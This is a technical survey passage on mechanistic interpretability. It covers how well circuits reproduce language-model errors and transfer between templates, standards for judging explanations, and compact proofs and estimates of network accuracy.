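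On other tasks, close calls explain more of a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers that were as close as the errors, agreement was only 46.7%. On a task about documenting Python functions, one circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers, 69.4% against 65.6%. Circuits don't always reproduce errors less often than correct answers, but the result for the name task is hard to dismiss.

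The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the harder science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit, yet the circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the name task, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

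### Restoring the heads behind the errors

The 26-head circuit keeps each head active at only one position in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues searched over 3,574 possible additions, each of which restores one head at one more position. The search rewarded matching the model's errors, and it penalized adding components and no longer matching the model's correct answers. It selected 63 additions.

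They then froze the extended circuit and ran it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. Extending the circuit raised its agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on the sentences the model got wrong, and lowered it from 99.3% to 98.9% on those the model got right. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers.

Two controls rule out simpler ways of getting this result. Random additions with the same structure reached between 17.3% and 41.3%. The researchers also kept the original circuit and raised the logit of the repeated name by a fixed amount, chosen to reduce agreement on the model's correct answers equally. This reached 20.4%. The restored heads therefore carry information about which sentences the model gets wrong, and don't just make the circuit wrong more often.

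Part of that information concerns the object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model answers "Courtney". The added heads bring in information about the bone, which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the name movers then attend more to "Courtney". To test this, the researchers gave the added heads object information from a version of the sentence with "snack" instead of "bone", and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. This substitution restored the right name in 107 of the 137 recovered errors. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

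In a second route to error, five first-layer heads change how the model represents the correct name. The name movers then retrieve it less, and the negative name movers retrieve it more. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

None of the usual accounts of the task mentions the object. The standard ablation makes the object easy to overlook, because averaging over sentences with different objects removes most of the information that distinguishes one object from another, such as a bone from a snack.

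### Scoring a written account on errors

All these percentages are for circuits, which produce answers using their trained weights. With a written account, a reader or a program has to work out each answer from the text. For example, the account "Answer with the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" gives the right name for every ordinary sentence, so its correct agreement is 100% and its error agreement is 0%. To raise its error agreement, the account would need a condition that identifies sentences the model will get wrong.

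The object seems worth investigating, but Zhang and colleagues did not identify which of its properties matters. Nobody can yet tell from the words "bone" and "snack" which one will cause problems. A researcher could propose a property, fix its wording, and ask someone else to apply it to new sentences.

When errors are rare, forecasts should be probabilities. Suppose 1,000 sentences have the proposed property and the model gets 50 of them wrong, when about 9 errors would be expected by chance. The property clearly predicts errors, but a reader who had to predict the model's answer to each sentence with a single name would still do best by always choosing the correct name. An account that gave each of these sentences a 5% chance of error would get credit for predicting the higher error rate.

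In tasks with many possible answers, an account must also predict which wrong answer the model will give. If an account predicts 168 for "226 − 68 =" and the model answers 148, the prediction is wrong even though both answers are incorrect. Surrogates fitted to a model's preferences, such as those for comparing lengths, can be scored similarly on new inputs.

### When both names are repeated

Another way to get informative inputs is to look for cases where the account should break down. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-2's method in three steps: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the remaining name, so step 2 removes both names and leaves none to output in step 3.

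| Passages | Average logit difference | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| One more "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| One more "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The rule identifies the passages that cause trouble but gives no output for them, so the procedure above counts each one as a miss. The author could add a fallback that chooses between the two names at random, which would predict a 50% error rate, or one that chooses the name that isn't the last subject, which would predict no errors. A fallback that chose wrongly 23.4% of the time would match the measured error rate, but only because the author had copied that rate into the rule.

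A logit difference measured with one wording may not carry over to another. Nainani and colleagues used similar passages, with "Mary was happy" as the extra clause, and measured an average logit difference of 2.12 instead of 1.23. An account of these passages needs to explain why some are harder for the model than others.

Wang and colleagues note that someone could have found these passages without knowing the circuit, so a fair baseline would be the predictions of someone who had never seen it. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a behavior their analysis of ordinary sentences doesn't cover.

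Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit itself on 200 passages of each type. If it carried out the three steps, it should have failed along with the rule.

| Passages | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Instead, the circuit gave the right name almost every time and outscored the full model. The test itself caused this. In the full model, heads that detect repetition can respond to both names, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". Running the circuit alone ablates the detection of "Mary", because it was never needed for ordinary sentences. Only the repetition signal for "John" remains, so the ablation in effect marks "John" as the name to avoid. Nainani and colleagues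 call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the subject's second occurrence.

Changing the wording affects the list of heads less than it affects the circuit's score. New circuit searches on these passages found the same heads, with extra connections from the added names. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original. A role diagram could therefore still be a good guide to which heads take part, even though a forecast based on running the circuit would miss nearly all the new errors.

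### Moving a circuit to a new template

Researchers usually present a circuit as the mechanism for a task, which implies that it should still work when the wording changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this on 32 variants of four tasks, which keep the task the same but change the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter. The team found a circuit on one variant, ran it on another, and compared its performance with that of the circuit found on the second variant. They counted a shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure.

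Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. For the name task in GPT-2 small, no pair transferred in both directions. Faithfulness sometimes fell sharply between variants. One task gives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

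Mixing the variants in one dataset would hide this. The researchers searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. A circuit can therefore be faithful to a whole dataset by containing parts of two mechanisms, and it would be wrong to describe it as a single algorithm.

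Before searching, they also tried sorting the examples by which connections mattered. The sorting largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. On the other pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

Different connections in two circuits don't by themselves show that the circuits use different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, found in five Pythia models using tokens of low, medium or high frequency. The circuits looked specialized for token frequency, but most of their distinctive connections helped on tokens of every frequency. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, as it did in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

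Both studies propose the same remedy, which is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. In the first study, the median overlap in connections was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap could not have distinguished the two groups.

The test result also depends on which connections the researcher keeps when running the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares keeping only the connections that the search selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit can appear to transfer because the test has added connections to it.

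### Choosing a circuit by its faithfulness

Researchers often choose which circuit to explain based on faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this leads researchers to the right circuit. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, scoring faithfulness by how closely each circuit matched the model's output probabilities on 100 prompts. They then measured performance on 100 new prompts, mostly as the share of the model's answers that each circuit reproduced. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

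Across four tasks in pretrained language models, resample ablation, which fills in missing activations from another prompt, misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in misranked pairs was only one or two percentage points, so many of them were near-ties, and differences that small are uncertain with 100 prompts. Zero ablation did much worse. Among edited versions of a circuit for completing a date range with a later year, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

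Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the altered signals that a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. A circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate those signals. In 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. For 96 of the pairs, at least one choice of signals to restore corrected the ranking on both the old and the new prompts. The search tried up to 50 choices per pair, so this figure would be more informative alongside the share of correct rankings that the same search could overturn. The test on new prompts also runs each circuit with the rest of the network ablated, so altered signals can affect its results too.

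### Simplified models outside their training data

Many accounts begin by simplifying the network, such as by keeping only the main directions in which activations vary. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to 10 levels deep.

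The second layer computes attention by comparing queries with keys. Reducing both to four dimensions produced a simplified network that made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions diverged considerably from it. Someone relying on the simplification would have underestimated how well the original network generalized.

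Another simplification had the opposite effect. It replaced the original network's attention, which falls almost entirely on one bracket at a time, with a strict choice of the highest-scoring bracket. This worked well up to the nesting depth seen in training. On deeper nesting, the original closed about 75% of brackets correctly, and the simplified network did slightly better. The small amounts of attention that the simplification removed had apparently contributed to the original's mistakes.

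Models trained to complete Java code also diverged from their simplifications on other programming languages. This was especially true of predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, where a short algorithm looks most convincing.

### The objection that a copy predicts perfectly

An account can correctly predict a network's behavior on new inputs and still be wrong about what causes it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks where several rules fit the training data equally well. They successfully used attention patterns on ordinary inputs to predict which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when they ablated the patterns, they found that some suppressed the rule they predicted, and so could not be its cause.

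A copy of the network is the extreme case of this objection. It predicts every answer on every input, including the errors about bones and repeated names, but someone who has it understands the network no better than before. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss a similar case, the complete record of a network's calculations on one input. They accept it as a valid explanation but not a good one, and draw on the philosophy of science for standards that would rule it out. The table applies some of these standards to a copy of GPT-2 small and to the three-step rule.

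| Standard | What it requires | Copy of GPT-2 small | Three-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Predictions that could turn out wrong | Met | Met where the rule gives an output |
| Causal content | A chain of steps through real parts of the network | Met | Met only if each step names its heads |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data the author didn't have | Met | Partly met |
| Simplicity | Few parts, or a short description | Not met, with 124 million weights | Met |
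| Hard to vary | No small change improves the balance of accuracy and length | Not met, since small changes to a weight rarely matter | Mostly met, since each step affects the answer |

They define the last standard with the score

$$\text{hv}(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where *k* is the complexity of the explanation *E*. An explanation is hard to vary if every nearby version scores lower. The formula penalizes patches. Take the rule "the model is right 99.3% of the time" and 1,000 sentences with 7 errors. Under this rule, the outcomes have a log-probability of about −60 bits. A list of the 7 errors would remove that penalty, but it takes about 57 bits to write, plus a few more to state its length. The patch gains nothing, and it is useless on the next 1,000 sentences. A condition on the object that picked out the same 7 sentences in 20 bits would gain about 40.

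How simple an explanation is depends on what the researcher counts, since a few lines of code can contain a small neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the right measure an open question. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they argue that brevity is not enough, because a compressed file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also want the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's.

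### Forecasting interventions

Testing an account's predictions about interventions answers much of the objection. An account that treats attention patterns as the cause of a rule they actually suppress would pass a test on new inputs, but it would predict the wrong effect of removing them. The plain-language rule for Mary and John makes no prediction about ablating a head, because it doesn't mention heads.

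It would also be hard to pass the test with a short account that only stored results, because the 26 heads in the name circuit form about 67 million possible sets to ablate. If a reader can use a one-page account to accurately predict the logit difference for a random sample of sets that its author never tried, the account must contain some regularity of the network. Wang and colleagues' search for sets on which their circuit and the model disagree suggests that such a test would be demanding, as does Anthropic's experiment with look-alike features, in which a language model often picked the wrong feature to inhibit.

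A copy of the network also passes this test, so the limit on length is essential. A researcher could also select the interventions for which the account works best, so someone else should choose them, or the researcher should draw them at random from a stated set.

An account of a component should predict more than that ablating it will do damage. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary loss. The sudden silencing also disrupts other regions, so it exaggerates that region's contribution. To identify a component's role, Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend stating its proposed operation and working out what should change, where and in which direction,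 and what should stay the same.

For the sentence about Sara and Courtney, a researcher could predict that object information from "snack" will change the answer to "Sara" by reducing the name movers' attention to "Courtney", and that replacing the hospital with a school in the same way will not change the answer. If replacing the hospital also changed the answer to "Sara", the first prediction would still be right, but the account's claim that the object in particular matters would be wrong.

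## Turning an account into a proof of accuracy

A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones someone has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used accounts of small transformers to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy across all its inputs.

### What a verifier computes

The proof comes from running a program called a verifier. It takes a network's weights θ and an account π, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, state the condition it has to meet:

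$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } \pi$$

The condition must hold even if the account is false. A false account may lead to a bound too low to be useful, but never to one above the true accuracy. The verifier therefore can't return 99% just because the account gives that as the accuracy. Researchers prove once, on paper, that their verifier meets this condition for all possible weights. Running it on a particular network then proves the bound for that network.

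Two measures describe the result:

- Tightness is the bound divided by the true accuracy, so 1 is best.
- Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. The time that researchers spend studying the network and writing the account doesn't count.

Two verifiers need no account. One always returns 0 as the lower bound on accuracy, which is true of any network and takes no computation. The other runs the network on every input, which gives a tight bound, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the input. Running the network on half the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of at most 50%, as Gross points out in AXRP's podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). An account is useful if it gives a higher bound than running the network on as many inputs as the same computation allows.

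### A network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differ only in their random seeds. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP layer. Average accuracy was 99.92%. The account of these networks makes four claims:

- Attention: the head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, whatever the last number in the input is.
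- Output: the head copies what it attends to, by raising that number's logit. This is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but that matters only when all four numbers are so small.
- Position: the order of the numbers hardly matters.
- Direct path: the last number also affects the output without passing through the head, but only slightly.

Given 7, 40, 33, 12, the head attends almost entirely to 40 and copies it. An input like 39, 39, 40, 39 is harder, because 40 gets only about 53% of the attention.

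### How the account removes cases

Suppose the largest number is *m*. Leaving out the small effects of position, the logit of a wrong answer *j* minus the logit of *m* is

$$d_j + \frac{\sum_i w(t_i)\,c_j(t_i)}{\sum_i w(t_i)}$$

where $t_i$ are the four numbers, $w(t)$ is proportional to the attention on *t*, $c_j(t)$ is the effect of copying *t*, and $d_j$ is the effect of the direct path. The network is right if this difference is negative for every *j*. Multiplying by the sum of the weights, which is positive, turns the condition into

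$$\sum_i w(t_i)\,[\,c_j(t_i) + d_j\,] < 0$$

Each number now contributes its own term to the sum. In 7, 40, 33, 12, replacing both 7 and 33 with whichever has the larger term cannot lower the sum. So if the network is right on 7, 40, 7, 12 and on 33, 40, 33, 12, it is also right on 7, 40, 33, 12.

The verifier can use this to count correct inputs without running them. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and the network is right whenever the other two numbers are equal and smaller than 40, unless they are 38 or 39. Since 40 can be in any of three places, these 40 checks guarantee 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the 4,800 inputs that contain one 40 and end in 12. The claim about position removes further cases, because the verifier can assume the worst order instead of checking every order. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, since the number of cases grows with the cube of the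 vocabulary size.

The claim about attention allows a shorter, subcubic proof. Among the numbers at least *g* below the maximum, the one exactly *g* below gets the most attention. The verifier can assume that the number with the most harmful output in this group gets that much attention, and check one case for the whole group. Because the direct path has little effect, the verifier can also use its worst value for every possible final number instead of checking each one against each maximum.

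The table counts the cases for four numbers. The last two columns ignore the order of the first three numbers, and the last column uses *g* = 1.

| Vocabulary | Every input | One smaller number at a time | Smaller numbers grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 10,000 | 760 | 172 |
| 0 to 63 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 | 6,301 |

### The bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the subcubic proof. These are the averages for some of them:

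| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step described below | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Subcubic, with attention simplified to one main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Subcubic, with attention handled in time proportional to its weights | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The same number of operations would be enough to run only a few of the 16.8 million inputs.

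The savings grow with the length of the input. Networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, yet the cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The averaging step uses knowledge of the network to tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose two effects depend on the same number. The first is −5 if the number is small and +5 if it is large, and the second is the reverse. Adding the worst value of each gives −10, but the true sum is always 0 because the number can't be both small and large. If the verifier first moves the average effect of the shared number from one part of the sum to the other, most of this error disappears. The step works well here because some parts of the network hardly vary with their other inputs.

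More faithful accounts also gave tighter bounds for the same computation. If attention depended only on the number attended to, a single pattern would describe the whole table of attention scores. In the trained networks, the main pattern was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. When Gross and colleagues compared networks under strategies that keep only the main pattern, the bound tended to be tighter in networks where that pattern dominated more. In the clearest case, the degree of dominance explained 41% of the variation in tightness.

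### Why small errors add up

Unlike an ablation, a proof has to bound whatever the account leaves out by assuming it takes its worst possible value. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. An experimenter could stop there, but a verifier must prove that these small effects never combine to change an answer.

Suppose a network has 400 unexplained effects that each change the right answer's lead by 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.2. In the worst case, they all reduce the lead, by a total of 4. A lead of 1 would be safe in practice, but the proof would fail because it has to cover the worst case.

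The problem gets worse when errors pass from one step to the next. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, each of which has one main pattern and a small remainder. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error in the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, which is feasible in a network this small. Gross explains in the interview that this would take much more computation if there were nonlinear steps between the matrices, because the verifier would have to check all the ways they could interact.

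Such errors may cancel only by chance, so it may be impossible to explain briefly why they do. Gross describes projects that respond by fine-tuning networks to suppress the noise, though a proof would then cover only the altered network.

### MLP layers and other tasks

Yip and colleagues applied the method to their account of modular addition, in which MLP neurons approximate an integral by adding up rectangles. In one network, the true error of this approximation was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Without running every input, the verifier could guarantee only upper bounds of 48% to 70%. These bounds assume that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors in neighbouring rectangles never cancel. They apply only to the approximation of the integral, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

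Wu and colleagues did obtain accuracy bounds for networks with a ReLU layer. Their networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 inputs. Their verifier works in four steps:

1. Use the account to build a simplified network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the simplified network.
3. Bound how much the real network's logits could differ from the simplified ones in favour of a wrong answer.
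4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than this difference.

They used it to compare two accounts. In the older one, each neuron responds the same way to certain rearrangements, such as all those that move one object to a particular place. This doesn't specify many of the weights, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for them, and the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks. The newer account also specifies how the weights of different neurons fit together, which makes the simplified network so symmetrical that a single run gives the lead for every input. With this account, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input.

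For roughly half the networks, even the newer account gave a bound of 0%. Many of these networks turned out not to fit the account, some because they lacked neurons it requires. The failed proofs helped the researchers find networks they didn't yet understand. A poor bound is still only weak evidence against an account, because the older account does describe real properties of the neurons. Earlier researchers had supported the older account with causal interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where it could not be true.

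### Estimates instead of guarantees

Another response to accumulating errors is to estimate their likely effect instead of assuming the worst case. In the interview, Gross suggests proving what the account explains and using random sampling or a similar method for the rest. This would require less computation, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace proofs with estimates calculated from a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, while random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. The explanation is input for an algorithm and may be as long and unreadable as the network itself. To prevent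 the explanation from just containing the answer, ARC requires the estimates to be accurate for randomly chosen questions about the network.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents such an estimator for networks with random weights. The estimator starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, without running any samples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that of sampling with the same computation. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. But random networks contain no learned algorithm, so this result doesn't test whether an account of one would improve the estimate.

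### What each form of account needs

A verifier can use an account only if the account specifies a simplified network and the verifier can bound how much that network differs from the real one. Equations and runnable programs come closest to meeting these conditions.

| Form | What the author must add |
|---|---|
| Equation | The values of its constants, and a bound on its error for every permitted input |
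| Extracted program | A bound on the effect of everything that pruning and simplification changed |
| Program for an attention head | What the head writes, the rest of the network, and a bound on the error in attention |
| Causal model | The alignment map, the calculation behind each rule, and a proof that they hold for all inputs, not just sampled swaps |
| List of partial rules | Weights, conditions that a program can compute from the input, and a bound on the components that match no rule |
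| Role diagram | A precise condition for each role, and the size of each effect |
| Plain language | A translation into one of the forms above |

A proof about a program, such as Michaud and colleagues' proof about their binary addition code, applies to the network only if the program and the network always give the same output.

Stating a role as a precise condition can reveal differences between heads that share the role's name. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied GPT-2's duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 0.10. They tried to prove that each head's most-attended token stays the same under any change of up to 0.0005 to the numbers that encode a sentence. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 0.10, but on only one for head 0.1. The proof covers only the head's attention, and it can fail even when the most-attended token stays the same,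 because the bound may be too loose.

Researchers can also prove properties of a circuit without an account of how it works. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found image-model circuits whose outputs provably stay within a set distance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region. Like a faithfulness score, such a proof doesn't test any account of how the circuit works.
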